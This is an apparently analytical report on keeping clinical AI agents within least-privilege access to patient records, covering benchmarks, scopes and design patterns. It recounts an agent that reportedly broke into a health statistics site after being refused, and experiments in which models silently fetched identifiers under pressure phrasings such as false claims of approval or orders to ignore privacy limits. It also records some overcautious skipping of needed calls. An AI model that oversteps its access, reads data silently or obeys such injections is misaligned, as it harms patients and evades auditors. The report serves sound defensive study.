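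Some of the gap may come from differences in subject matter rather than the position of the instruction. *MPIB* built its direct attacks from medical exam questions and its indirect ones from questions about research evidence. Another model scored the answers, and more than a quarter of its scores were unreadable. The benchmark counts unreadable scores as the worst outcome, which makes the absolute rates hard to trust.

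Telling a model to put the hospital's instructions first had mixed effects. In tests with planted documents, this instruction cut the rate of serious harm from 7.8% to 1.6% for one large Qwen model but raised the rate of moderate or worse harm from 58% to 75% for the smaller Llama model.

*MPIB* measures bad clinical advice. It doesn't test whether a model opens the wrong chart or sends data to an outsider, so its results can't stand in for a disclosure rate. A model can use medical knowledge to recognize a dangerous dose and refuse to recommend it, but a request for another patient's medication list contains no medical error to detect.

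### An agent without a login

In September 2026 the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its health data sites in June, without any prompt injection. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a flaw in a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data without an account or password.

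The site held statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. The company's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, but it didn't email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until September 10. The email sat unread for a day and a half. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

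EchoLeak is a much closer parallel to a manipulated portal agent than this case, in which the agent had no credentials to misuse. This case is still relevant because neither the agent's assignment nor the first refusal kept it within bounds. If a hospital limits an agent only through its instructions, or through a filter in the agent's own software, a fault there leaves the charts exposed. The record system itself has to check each request against the agent's permissions, and it has to be secure enough that an agent can't bypass the check. Repeated refusals should also alert a person, because the agent may next try another way to reach the records.

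## An experiment on agents that read identifiers they do not need

The simplest way to limit what an agent reads is to add a few sentences to its standing instructions, which requires no change to the EHR. In a 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues tested how well this works. They measured how often agents fetched patients' identifiers for tasks that didn't need them, and how often the final answer didn't show that they had done so. Fetching identifiers needlessly in the experiment isn't necessarily a HIPAA violation.

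### Fake identifiers in 374,000 trials

Lee and colleagues generated records for 100 synthetic patients and gave each one unique fake identifiers, called canaries, which a program could search for later. The agent had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results, with names and dates removed. The third, the identifier tool, returned ten identifiers at once, including the patient's name, date of birth, social security number and passport number. Its description always stated that it was restricted to tasks that involved matching records or needed identity, contact or insurance details.

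Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes drugs, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking drug interactions. The other four, which included confirming a phone number and looking up a record number, could not be done without them.

The agent worked under one of four levels of instruction:

- *Adversarial:* gather everything available with every tool. This was a deliberate worst case.
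- *No rule:* an ordinary prompt for a diagnostic assistant.
- *Mild rule:* access identifiers only when strictly necessary.
- *Strict policy:* an institutional policy based on the minimum necessary rule, which named the identifier tool as restricted.

Lee and colleagues also phrased the requests in seven ways. One was plain, and in the other six the user claimed to be a senior auditor, demanded a particular data format, claimed there was an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy limits, told it to fetch the full record first, or claimed that all tool calls had already been approved.

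Each full run had 22,000 trials, 14,000 of them on tasks that needed no identifiers. Three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus) were run five times each, with the pressure phrasings reworded. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were run only once each because of the cost. The total was 17 runs and 374,000 trials.

### Comparing tool calls with answers

In the first phase of each trial, the model read the request and chose its tools, and the software recorded every call. In the second phase, the model wrote its answer from what the tools had returned and could make no further calls. A program then searched the answer for the patient's canaries, which could only have come from the identifier tool.

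Suppose the task is to stage a patient's kidney disease. An agent that fetches her laboratory results and an agent that also fetches her passport number can give exactly the same correct answer. The difference shows only in the record of calls. Among *N* trials that needed no identifiers, let *a* be the number in which the agent called the identifier tool and no canary appeared in the answer, and *b* the number in which it called the tool and a canary did appear. Then:

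Invocation rate = (a + b) / N

Silent access rate = a / N

Audit gap = a / (a + b)

The audit gap is the share of needless access that a reviewer would miss by reading only the answers. With no privacy rule, for example, GPT-5.5 called the identifier tool in about 18 of 3,500 trials, and about 16 of those calls were silent. That gives an invocation rate of 0.51%, a silent access rate of 0.46% and an audit gap of roughly 89%. The search could miss a paraphrased identifier, so the silent access rates are upper limits.

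Other tests have found that an agent's final text does not reliably show what it has read. *AgentSCOPE* (2026) found leaks in the final outputs of 24% to 40% of cases, but most privacy violations arose earlier, in the user's instructions and tool responses. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) includes a case in which the model's reply counted as a refusal even though its tool call had requested a patient's record, including PHI.

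### How often the models read too much

The table pools the three levels without the adversarial instruction, for a total of 10,500 trials per model. The audit gaps and the GPT-5.5 row are calculated from the rates Lee and colleagues report.

| Model | Invocation rate | Silent access rate | Audit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 52% |
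| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17% | 0.15% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | – |

Instructions made a large difference to the first three models. They called the identifier tool needlessly in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials under the adversarial instruction, depending on the model, but did so in 1.3% to 6.7% under the strict policy. Between 48% and 93% of the needless calls under the strict policy were not evident from the answer.

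These averages are a poor guide to how often an agent in a clinic would read identifiers it does not need, because six of the seven phrasings put pressure on the agent. With a plain request, the three models called the tool needlessly in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials across the same three levels. When the user claimed, with no support in the trial, that the calls had been approved, the rate was 43% to 76%.

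Under the strict policy, each model's silent access came from a single phrasing. This was the claim of approval for DeepSeek and Qwen, and the order to ignore privacy limits for GPT-OSS. The highest silent access rate for any model was 6.2% of all trials. Each phrasing made up a seventh of the trials, so that model silently read identifiers about 43% of the time when given the phrasing that worked on it. The 6.2% figure understates the risk because an attacker would use that phrasing every time.

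Claude Opus 4.8 never called the identifier tool needlessly, even when its instructions told it to use every tool. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials under that adversarial instruction, and never under the mild rule or the strict policy. But Opus also skipped 15.4% of the calls that the identifier tasks required under the mild rule. A clerk who asked it to confirm a patient's phone number would sometimes have got no useful answer, and might reasonably have asked the IT department to remove the rule.

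Reading the identifiers brought no clear benefit. Another model scored the clinical answers on a four-point scale, and answers written after a needless call scored no better overall than answers written without one. DeepSeek scored 0.86 points higher with the identifiers when the user claimed approval, but partly because a quarter of its answers without them contained only tool-call code. The scoring was not very reliable, since a second model's scores agreed with the first's only fairly well.

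Lee and colleagues also read the reasoning that four of the models produced before acting. When the three weaker models called the tool needlessly, their reasoning often cited the user's instructions or the goal of collecting everything first. In 8% to 30% of these calls, depending on the model, the reasoning identified the data as PHI, but the model made the call anyway. Written reasoning may not reflect the real cause of a choice, and the two models that classified the reasoning agreed on this category only 54% of the time.

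### Three gates

Lee and colleagues also tested three pre-execution gates on 1,356 needless and 3,832 needed calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strict policy. DeepSeek judged its own proposals in the first gate, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them in the second. The third gate was a fixed rule that looked up whether the task was one of the four that need identifiers.

| Gate | Needless calls allowed | Needed calls blocked |
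|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.885% (12) | 1.253% (48) |
| Different model | 0% | 0.574% (22) |
| Fixed rule | 0% | 0% |

The two model gates received the user's request, the policy, the tool's description, the proposed call and DeepSeek's reasoning, but none of the patient's identifiers. All 12 needless calls that DeepSeek let through came from requests to ignore privacy limits.

These figures are upper bounds on how well such gates would work, because Lee and colleagues gave the two model gates the same criterion they had used to sort the tasks, which was whether a task intrinsically needed identifiers. The fixed rule used the resulting labels, so it could not make an error. In a hospital, someone has to write the criterion, and some real requests will not fit it. The test on needed calls was also easy, since it covered only plain requests and claimed emergencies.

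DeepSeek proposed 1,356 needless calls to the identifier tool, even though the tool's description gave it nearly the same criterion it used as a gate. When asked separately, as the gate, whether each call was necessary, it rejected 99% of them. It could evidently apply the criterion when that was its only job, so much of the problem probably lay in weighing the criterion against a user who was pressing for the data.

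*AgentPrivArena* (2026) suggests how a gate performs when the sorting is less tidy. It ran 389 general tasks with five agents and tested a gate that checked their outgoing text, which is harder to judge than a call to one clearly labelled tool. The gate lowered leakage from 46.8% to 17.8%. Most of the remaining leaks never reached the gate for a decision, because the software that tracked what the agent had read missed 29.5% of the facts.

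A gate that is itself a language model has another weakness to injection. It reads the request and the agent's reasoning, and if the agent has just read a planted letter, that reasoning may repeat the attacker's argument for opening the record. Such an argument cannot change the outcome of a fixed rule, provided that ordinary software, not the agent, determines the current task. Lee and colleagues think a fixed rule is sufficient where the task type is known. They would add a model only where the purpose must be inferred from free text, because the model requires an extra call and may send the request to a second company.

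### What the experiment left out

Lee and colleagues tested only pressure from the user, not indirect injection, which an agent reading portal messages and referral letters would mostly face. Models may be influenced less by a claim of approval in a scanned letter than by the same claim from the clinician using them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested indirect attacks on medical agents. Attempts to make the agents collect or expose unnecessary personal data succeeded in 0% to 56.7% of cases, depending on the model and the software around it.

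Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested a defense against injected text in an application that writes medical reports. He planted instructions in clinical text fields and in retrieved X-ray records, then compared the original design with one that split the work among several agents and listed the tools each could call. Software blocked any call not on the list. In 25 trials per design that aimed to misuse tools, seven attacks succeeded against the original and none against the redesign. In six of those seven cases, the model in the redesign still attempted the injected call, but the software blocked it. Disclosures of patient records fell from seven to none.

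Planted text could still change the diagnosis, however, and such changes made up 32 of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign. No tool list could have prevented them, since writing a diagnosis was the agent's job. Kearns used five small models, scored the attacks himself and changed many things at once, so only the six blocked calls are clearly due to the list. They are good evidence only that a gate can block a tool call after the model has followed the planted text.

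The synthetic records were also much tidier than real ones. Identifiers came from one tool and clinical facts from two others. In a hospital, a single note may contain clinical facts, the patient's name and her daughter's address, so an agent that needs the facts also gets the identifiers. Blocking the identifier tool would then achieve little. Lee and colleagues also did not count needless reading of clinical facts, although a psychiatric history is usually more sensitive than a phone number. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents and found that they protected explicit identifiers and credentials far better than contextual and behavioural information, so a test limited to identifiers may overstate how well agents protect private information.

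The tools returned data only on the patient in the task, so the experiment measured how much an agent reads about that patient. It did not test how readily an agent would open another patient's chart, which is the larger danger when the agent inherits a nurse's access.

### Rules in the prompt when nobody is attacking

Agents can also read too much when nobody pressures them. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 ordinary tasks in health care and 15 other fields. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory values and could request either those two fields or the whole patient record, which included a national identity number and home address. Depending on the model, agents fetched more data than the task required in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases.

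This is far more than the 0.3% to 1.3% that Lee and colleagues found with plain requests. The two studies used different models, tasks and data layouts. An agent in *PrivacyPeek* could often over-read by making an ordinary request slightly too broad, whereas Lee and colleagues put the identifiers behind a separate tool with a warning on it. That separation may account for part of the difference, and a hospital could separate identifiers in the same way for at least the structured parts of a chart.

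Zhang and colleagues then added a privacy instruction for five of the agents. It lowered their over-reading rates by 3.7 to 12.7 percentage points, but each rate stayed above half its original level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 48.2% to 36.5%. More capable agents also tended to over-read more, the opposite of the pattern in Lee and colleagues' two strongest models. Most of the ten agents were older, so newer training may explain some of the contrast.

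*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested the effect of labelling each tool with its level of privilege, across 544 scenarios and eight models. With the labels, agents chose needlessly powerful tools up to 19.3 points less often, but on most models the labels alone mainly delayed that choice until the standard tools had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped further, and in the best case agents finished 51.1% of tasks without a risky tool, up from 18.8%.

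### PERMIT and data the model already has

It is harder for an instruction to prevent disclosure once the restricted data is already in the model's context. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on hospital documents and questions from users in four roles, such as doctors and accountants, each with four levels of permission. Without any permission rules in the prompt, both models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of cases.

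Stating the rules in the prompt cut this to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 42.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. It also made Qwen's answers omit more of what the user was allowed to see. When users attacked the Llama model by telling it to ignore its rules or claiming higher privileges, it leaked in 14.0% of cases. These models are old and very small by late 2026 standards, so the 14.0% is not an estimate for a current clinical agent. The large gap between two models of similar size is more informative, because a hospital that changes models could keep the same instruction and get a very different leak rate.

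PERMIT is an alternative to the written rule. Sun and colleagues compared a model's internal representations with and without each permission, and found that most of the change lay along a small number of directions. For Qwen, 13 of 3,584 dimensions captured 80% of it. For each permission level, they trained a small adjustment along such directions and applied it while the model wrote. With the better version of the method, Llama leaked in 1.0% of attacked cases. They offer no formal guarantee and describe PERMIT as a supplement to existing access control. Like the written rule, it acts only after the record has reached the model.

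### What an instruction can be relied on to do

A prompt-level rule is worth having because it takes almost no effort to add and, in Lee and colleagues' experiment, it prevented most needless reading. It suits choices where an occasional mistake is tolerable, such as whether an agent answering a question about blood pressure tablets also reads the patient's old physiotherapy notes.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made no needless calls in 7,000 trials each under the mild rule and the strict policy, but those trials used five clinical tasks and one wording of each of seven requests, and nobody adjusted the wording after a failure. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, people who could keep adjusting their attacks succeeded against every model. A hospital that buys a model with a good record should expect fewer successful attacks, but shouldn't rely on the model alone to protect other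 patients' charts.

Stricter wording is no guarantee either, because the agent may refuse work it should do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should judge least-privilege controls by false denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. For an instruction, this means testing it on tasks that need the data and tasks that don't, and retesting whenever the model changes. Lee and colleagues would also let staff override a gate's refusal, with a logged reason, because people tend to find ways around a block they can't override.

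Instructions do not change which records the agent's credentials can open. The record system therefore still needs to limit access to other patients' charts, and a claim of approval in a letter has no effect on that limit.

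## SMART on FHIR scopes and access limited to one patient and task

A US hospital with a certified EHR can already use SMART on FHIR to limit an agent to one patient's chart. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the common format for exchanging health records, published by the standards organisation HL7. It divides a record into resources. A laboratory result or blood pressure reading is an Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a note or scanned letter is usually a DocumentReference. An app uses SMART on FHIR to get a token to read some of these resources. A team at Boston Children's Hospital developed SMART on FHIR, and US regulations require every certified EHR to support it, according to SMART Health IT's *Comments on FDA Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

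### From an open chart to an expired token

HL7's *SMART App Launch*, now at version 2.2.0, builds on OAuth 2.0, a general standard for giving one program limited access to another. The hospital registers the app once. After that, an agent answering the patient with the blood pressure tablets would get its access like this:

1. *Launch.* The nurse opens the patient's chart and starts the agent. The EHR gives the agent's software a code that stands for this session.
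2. *Patient context.* The software returns the code when it asks for access. The EHR uses it to look up which chart the nurse has open, so the choice of patient doesn't depend on anything the agent has read.
3. *Requested scopes.* The software lists the kinds of data it wants. HL7 advises developers to ask for the minimum necessary, in both data and time.
4. *Approval.* The EHR applies the hospital's policy and may also ask the nurse. It can grant less than the software requested.
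5. *Token.* The EHR issues an authorisation code, which usually expires in about a minute, and the software exchanges it for an access token. The EHR also returns the granted scopes and the patient's identifier.
6. *Reading.* The software attaches the token to every request. The record server checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the data.
7. *Expiry.* HL7 recommends that tokens last no more than an hour. The software can renew one if the EHR allows it, but it can't gain new permissions by doing so.

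The model takes no part in this. A sentence in a scanned letter might make it request another patient's chart, but the record server would reject the request. This protection assumes that the software keeps the token out of the model's input. SMART uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and an attacker could get an agent to send out a token in its input like any other text.

HL7 doesn't require the EHR to notify an app when the user switches to another chart. If the nurse switches charts while the agent is working, the token still gives access only to the first patient's records, but a draft about that patient could appear beside another patient's chart. The hospital can prevent this with FHIRcast, a companion standard for notifying apps of such changes, or by ending the agent's session when the chart closes.

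### Three grants compared

A scope begins with `patient`, `user` or `system`, which determines whose data the app can reach. The resource type follows, with an asterisk for all types, and then letters for the permitted actions, such as `r` for read and `s` for search. A condition after a question mark can narrow the scope further. For a manipulated reply agent, three possible grants differ enormously:

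- `system/*.rs` lets the agent read and search everything the hospital has configured it to access, without reference to any user. If that is the whole EHR, an injected instruction could make the agent fetch any patient's chart or search for everyone with a particular diagnosis.
- `user/*.rs` lets it read whatever the nurse who authorised it can read. This is inherited access written as a scope.
- `patient/Observation.rs?category=…|laboratory` lets it read the laboratory results of the patient whose chart is open. The dots stand for a web address that identifies the list of categories. The agent can't fetch this patient's notes, or anything about anyone else.

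The last grant is too narrow for the example, because the agent also needs a list of the tablets the patient takes. It would need `patient/MedicationRequest.rs`, probably `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs`, and a second Observation scope for vital signs, since her blood pressure readings may explain the dizziness. Version 2 added the condition after the question mark. Version 1 scopes restricted data only by resource type, so an agent that needed laboratory results got every other kind of observation too.

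An agent that drafts replies overnight is harder to limit this way, because the EHR has no open chart from which to identify the patient. SMART's Backend Services method supports unattended software, but it uses system scopes. These aren't limited to one patient, so the most convenient way to automate an in-basket is also the most dangerous. A hospital could have the agent start drafting only when a nurse opens the message, though she would have to wait a little for the draft. It could also put ordinary software between the agent and the record server to reject any request that isn't about the sender of the message.

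Scopes also suit scheduling agents poorly. HL7's draft guide *Data Access Policies* acknowledges that scopes can't limit an app to a particular pool of patients or to certain fields within a resource. A hospital that wants its scheduling agent to see only one clinic's patients, or only the time and type of each visit, needs another layer of control. HL7 is in the early stages of developing a Permission resource for writing such rules in machine-readable form.

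### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to read only what the user, the agent, the task and the current patient all allow. In set notation:

Access = User ∩ Agent ∩ Task ∩ Patient

*User* is everything the nurse may read. *Agent* is everything the hospital permits this agent to read for any of its jobs. *Task* is the kinds of data needed to answer this message, and *Patient* is everything in this patient's chart. Suppose the reply agent may read laboratory results, vital signs, prescriptions, allergies and vaccinations, and answering a question about dizziness requires all but the vaccinations.

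| Request | User | Agent | Task | Patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her potassium result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Another patient's prescriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Her vaccinations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Her psychiatric notes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| A restricted result of hers that the nurse can't open | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |

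The second row shows the attack that inherited access allows. The last row shows that the main advantage of inherited access is kept, since the nurse can't use the agent to see more than she could by herself.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same principle to chains of delegation, where a person instructs one agent and that agent instructs another. The last agent gets only the unexpired permissions that every member of the chain holds. Delegation can therefore remove permissions but never add them, even if an attacker controls one of the agents.

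The rule works only if trustworthy software supplies all four sets. If the agent can specify the patient or task, anyone who wrote the text it has just read can do so too. In the example, the EHR knows which patient's portal account sent the message, and the hospital can tie the task to the in-basket where the message arrived. Someone who has taken over a patient's portal account would still get an agent limited to that patient, which would put that patient at risk but not others.

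### Filtering before retrieval

A hospital can also let the agent fetch the whole record, then remove what the agent shouldn't reveal. This is easier to add to an existing system but protects much less.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, illustrates the difference in a reference design for health agents. AWS sells the services that the design uses and reports no test results for it, so it is best read as a proposal. In its example, a caseworker at an insurer asks an agent whether a patient qualifies for an MRI of the lower back. In the version without safeguards, the agent calls a tool to check the patient's coverage, and the tool returns her full record, including her social security number, address and claims history. This data then spreads into the agent's answer, its stored memory and its logs.

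A filter applied afterwards has to catch the data in each of those places, and in any message or web request the agent sends. It also has to recognise data that the model has paraphrased or encoded, perhaps because an attacker told it to. In the *AgentPrivArena* tests, most of the remaining leaks got past the gate because it had failed to track the data.

In the protected version, the tool returns only the patient's coverage status and whether the provider is in the insurer's network. AWS puts controls at three levels:

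- At the tool level, a policy lists which tools each agent can call. The agent in the example can check eligibility but can't open billing.
- At the field level, each tool returns only the fields the caseworker needs.
- At the record level, each tool checks the caseworker's own token before it returns a patient's record and doesn't simply trust the agent.

Limiting access to individual fields would fill a gap in SMART scopes. An agent that needs a patient's name to greet her might get a scope for the Patient resource, which can also hold her address and date of birth. A tool that returns only her name avoids exposing the other fields.

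Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the German company cognovis, made a similar point on a July 2026 call described in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026). When a doctor has a record open, the system has already identified the patient, so it can reduce the structured fields to, for example, an age group and diagnosis codes before sending them to a model. He preferred this to removing personal details from free text afterwards.

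### Separate identities and delegated tokens

An intersection needs an *Agent* set, so the record system must be able to tell the agent from the nurse. In an August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, the US standards institute NIST argued that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. It called sharing a person's credentials with an agent a bad idea in every context. It also recommended short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work only with their intended service, and noted that standards under development would reduce an agent's permissions each time it delegates work.

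The post is part of a project that began in February with a concept paper. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed linking each agent's actions to both its own identity and a user's. They left open how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and asked the public for answers. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, summarises the comments and invites more on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper has "AI".) The project is meant to end in a practice guide with worked examples, but the concept paper suggests uses in office work, security and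 software development, not health care.

In responses to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security, the most common requests included scoped credentials, least privilege and a policy layer that enforces fixed rules, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). There seems to be little disagreement about the principle, but writing the rules is much harder than agreeing on it.

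The most detailed proposal for health records is the Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* (2026), an August draft that may later become an HL7 standard. A permission ticket is a signed statement that an app exchanges for an access token. It names the patient and limits what the record holder may release. It can also name the person or organisation on whose behalf the app is asking, and the issuer can tie it to the app's cryptographic key so that no other software can use it. A ticket issued for the reply agent could therefore identify the patient, the nurse and the agent. The draft includes a version of the intersection rule, in which the record holder grants only scopes that appear in both the ticket and the app's request, then narrows them according to local policy.

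An app can present a ticket without a user logging in to the record holder's system, so something similar might suit the agent that drafts replies overnight. But the draft's four ticket types are for other purposes, such as patients' access to their own data and insurers' decisions on claims. The draft also lets each record holder, or its network, decide whether AI agents may use tickets.

In October 2026 SMART Health IT, the team behind SMART, argued for using scopes with agents in a statement to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It said that an app connected with read-only scopes can't place an order through that connection, "however it reasons". The team wants the FDA to treat narrow scopes as evidence of safety and to expect developers to document which scopes an AI device requests and why. It also recommends CDS Hooks, an HL7 standard that lets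 software show a clinician a suggested action instead of carrying it out.

In February, however, the same team had asked another US agency to ensure that EHR vendors, when setting fees and contract terms, treat an agent working through a user's normal screens like that user. The team was reasonably worried that vendors would overcharge for agents or shut them out. But SMART scopes limit only the SMART connection, so an agent that clicks through the nurse's screens under her login has her full access, whatever scopes the hospital has written.

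### What the major EHRs support

Version 8.0.1 of HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* lists the scopes a certified US system must support. Twenty-four cover whole resource types, such as prescriptions or allergies, and eight cover narrower categories of conditions and observations, including laboratory results and vital signs. A hospital's certified EHR should therefore be able to limit an agent to one patient's laboratory results.

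Oracle Health, a large EHR vendor, announced support for SMART App Launch version 2 features in January 2025 (Hong, 2025, *Support for new SMART App Launch v2.0.0 features*). Developers could choose the version when registering a new app, so an app on the older version may still have the broader scopes. Epic's developer site lists two newer products for agents, open.epic MCP and Agent Factory Connectors. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect models to tools. It can use OAuth tokens, but a hospital can't tell from the name how narrow those tokens are, so it should ask before buying.

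A hospital should also test whether its server enforces the scopes. Mandel (2021), in *SMARTv2 Epic Endpoint*, described asking an Epic test server for permission to read and search one patient's observations. The server granted him permission to create them, which he hadn't requested, and no permission to search, yet his searches still worked. He suspected that the server applied only the scopes registered for the app and ignored the ones the app requested. This was a test server nearly six years ago, and Epic may well have fixed the problem since. But a hospital can check its own server in minutes by requesting a narrow token, seeing which scopes come back, and then trying to read something the server should refuse.

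### Notes, changing tasks and missed allergies

The most serious practical objection to scopes is that they work by category, and a clinical note doesn't fit into one. One paragraph may mention the patient's potassium, her drinking and her daughter's address. US Core recommends a single scope for all clinical notes, and doesn't require systems to support it. Conditions in a scope also can't exclude data, so if a resource belongs to two categories, a scope for one of them gives access to it even if the hospital meant to withhold the other.

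The simplest response is to issue a token that doesn't grant access to notes. The Argonaut Project suggests omitting notes from automated release so that a person can review them first. An agent could probably still answer many portal messages, since it doesn't need notes to say whether a blood test was normal. Withholding notes won't work for an agent that summarises charts, because that task consists largely of reading them.

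Another option is to label sensitive notes so that the record server can withhold them, which specialists call segmentation. FHIR has security labels for this, but a person or program has to apply them correctly to years of free text. The Argonaut Project still lists how precise the classification must be as one of its open questions on restricted data. A model could label the notes, but it would make mistakes, and a letter from an outsider might contain text designed to mislead it.

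Tasks also change midway. Suppose the agent finds that the patient's potassium is high and needs an old cardiology letter to interpret it. Renewing the token can't add access to the letter, so the agent needs a new grant. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), the secure option is to clear what the agent has read and restart it with new permissions, but then the agent loses its work. If it instead keeps its context, text from an attacker may be influencing the request for more access.

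A reply agent can reasonably stop and let the nurse either read the letter herself or add it in a new session. But she can't do this at every step. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve requests without thinking because an agent asks so often, and HL7 notes that users offered a "select all" option for scopes often take it. The hospital should therefore make the usual scopes broad enough that such requests are rare, while keeping those scopes within one chart.

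Someone also has to write these policies. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. A general agent has only a request in ordinary language, and working out permissions from that request safely is still a research problem. This is a strong objection to narrow scopes for a general assistant, but not for an agent with one job, because a hospital can write a policy for portal replies once and reuse it for every message. HIPAA already requires the hospital to decide which categories of data each class of staff needs, and if the FDA adopted the SMART team's proposal, developers of AI devices would have to supply a first draft of the scopes. The hospital would still need people to maintain the policies, ideally a clinician and a privacy officer together, because an IT department can't easily judge whether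 a question about dizziness calls for kidney results.

Missing data can hurt the patient. The SMART team gives the example of a patient who asks an AI tool about her insulin dose, where the risk depends on whether the tool can see her current dose, recent glucose values and kidney function. Allergies have their own resource type, so a hospital can include them in every task that involves medicines. It should, because exposing a penicillin allergy usually does much less harm than missing it. But a doctor may have recorded a reaction only in a note, and an agent without access to notes would miss it. The agent's draft should at least list the data the agent couldn't see, preferably in a fixed message from the software, because an injected instruction could suppress a warning written by the model.

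Nobody appears to have measured how many tasks a clinical agent fails because of narrow scopes. Tallam's test program applied the intersection rule correctly in every trial and took millionths of a second per decision, so speed is no obstacle. He left a test with live agents for later work. The closest evidence is from Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the mild rule that made Claude Opus 4.8 skip some necessary calls was a written instruction rather than a scope. A hospital could get a better estimate by running an agent on a few hundred old messages, once with a broad token and once with a narrow one, and having clinicians compare the drafts.

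### What one patient's chart still exposes

Limiting an agent to one patient removes the largest risk, the exposure of other patients' charts, but that patient's chart may still contain information they want to keep from particular people. The laboratory category includes HIV tests, pregnancy tests and drug screens as well as potassium tests. An app can use the scope syntax to request specific tests by code, although US Core doesn't require EHRs to support this.

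The father's message about his daughter's asthma is a harder case. All four sets in the intersection allow the agent to read her contraceptive prescription, because the nurse, agent, task and patient are all correct.

A hospital could add a fifth set, for what the recipient of the reply may see. Many portals already hide some of a teenager's data from parents, and the record server could apply the same limits to the agent when the message comes from a parent's login. The agent then could not reveal the contraceptive prescription, but it also could not detect that the contraceptive interacts with another drug, so a clinician with the full chart would have to check any reply about medicines.

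## Designs that separate untrusted text from patient data

Before an agent starts work, a SMART scope limits which data it can read, regardless of the text it later processes. A hospital can also change an agent's access rights based on what the agent has already read, or divide the work so that the model processing untrusted text never handles patient data. Researchers have tested such designs mostly on office tasks, so applying them to a hospital takes some guesswork.

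### Three conditions for disclosure

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which EchoLeak exploited, is the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents theft by injection. For example, a hostile letter can't make an agent leak a patient's chart if the agent can't open the chart or can't send anything out.

Willison (2026) argues in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that removing one condition is the only reliable defence, because an attacker will eventually find the 1% of attacks that a filter misses. He thinks the ability to send data is generally the easiest to remove.

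This reasoning applies only to data theft by prompt injection. The Otter assistant in Ontario disclosed patient data without any hostile text, and a reply to the father who asks about his daughter's asthma could do the same.

The portal reply agent seems to need all three to do its job, but they are dangerous only when a single component has all of them. A designer can split the job among several components so that each lacks at least one.

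### A medical chatbot redesigned three times

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs. Their common principle is that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, but think agents built for one application can.

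One of the paper's ten case studies is a chatbot that gives patients a diagnosis. The model summarises a patient's symptoms and searches a database of medical information. If it finds no suitable answer, it asks a doctor. It then puts the answer into language the patient can understand. The database and the doctor are trustworthy, but the patient may not be. She could manipulate what the chatbot presents as the doctor's advice, which could cause the provider reputational or legal trouble. The same methods apply to the theft of patient charts, which this case doesn't involve.

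In the first redesign, software deletes the patient's original message before the model writes the answer. Instructions in her message can no longer affect the answer directly, but they can still get into the model's summary of her symptoms, which stays in the context. A doctor who reads the summary would probably notice an obvious attack but might miss one written in invisible characters, and the database has no similar check. Deleting the message also means the answer ignores anything the summary left out.

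The second redesign also deletes the summary before the write-up, so nothing derived from the patient's message reaches that step and she can't manipulate the wording. However, the answer can't respond to how she described the problem. She can also still distort the summary that goes to the doctor or the database, and so get advice for the wrong symptoms.

In the third redesign, the summary becomes a form with no open-ended answers. A field that accepts only "mild", "moderate" or "severe" can't carry an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this design to keep most of the chatbot's usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format, which is a large assumption in medicine. A patient could still give false answers, as she could to a doctor.

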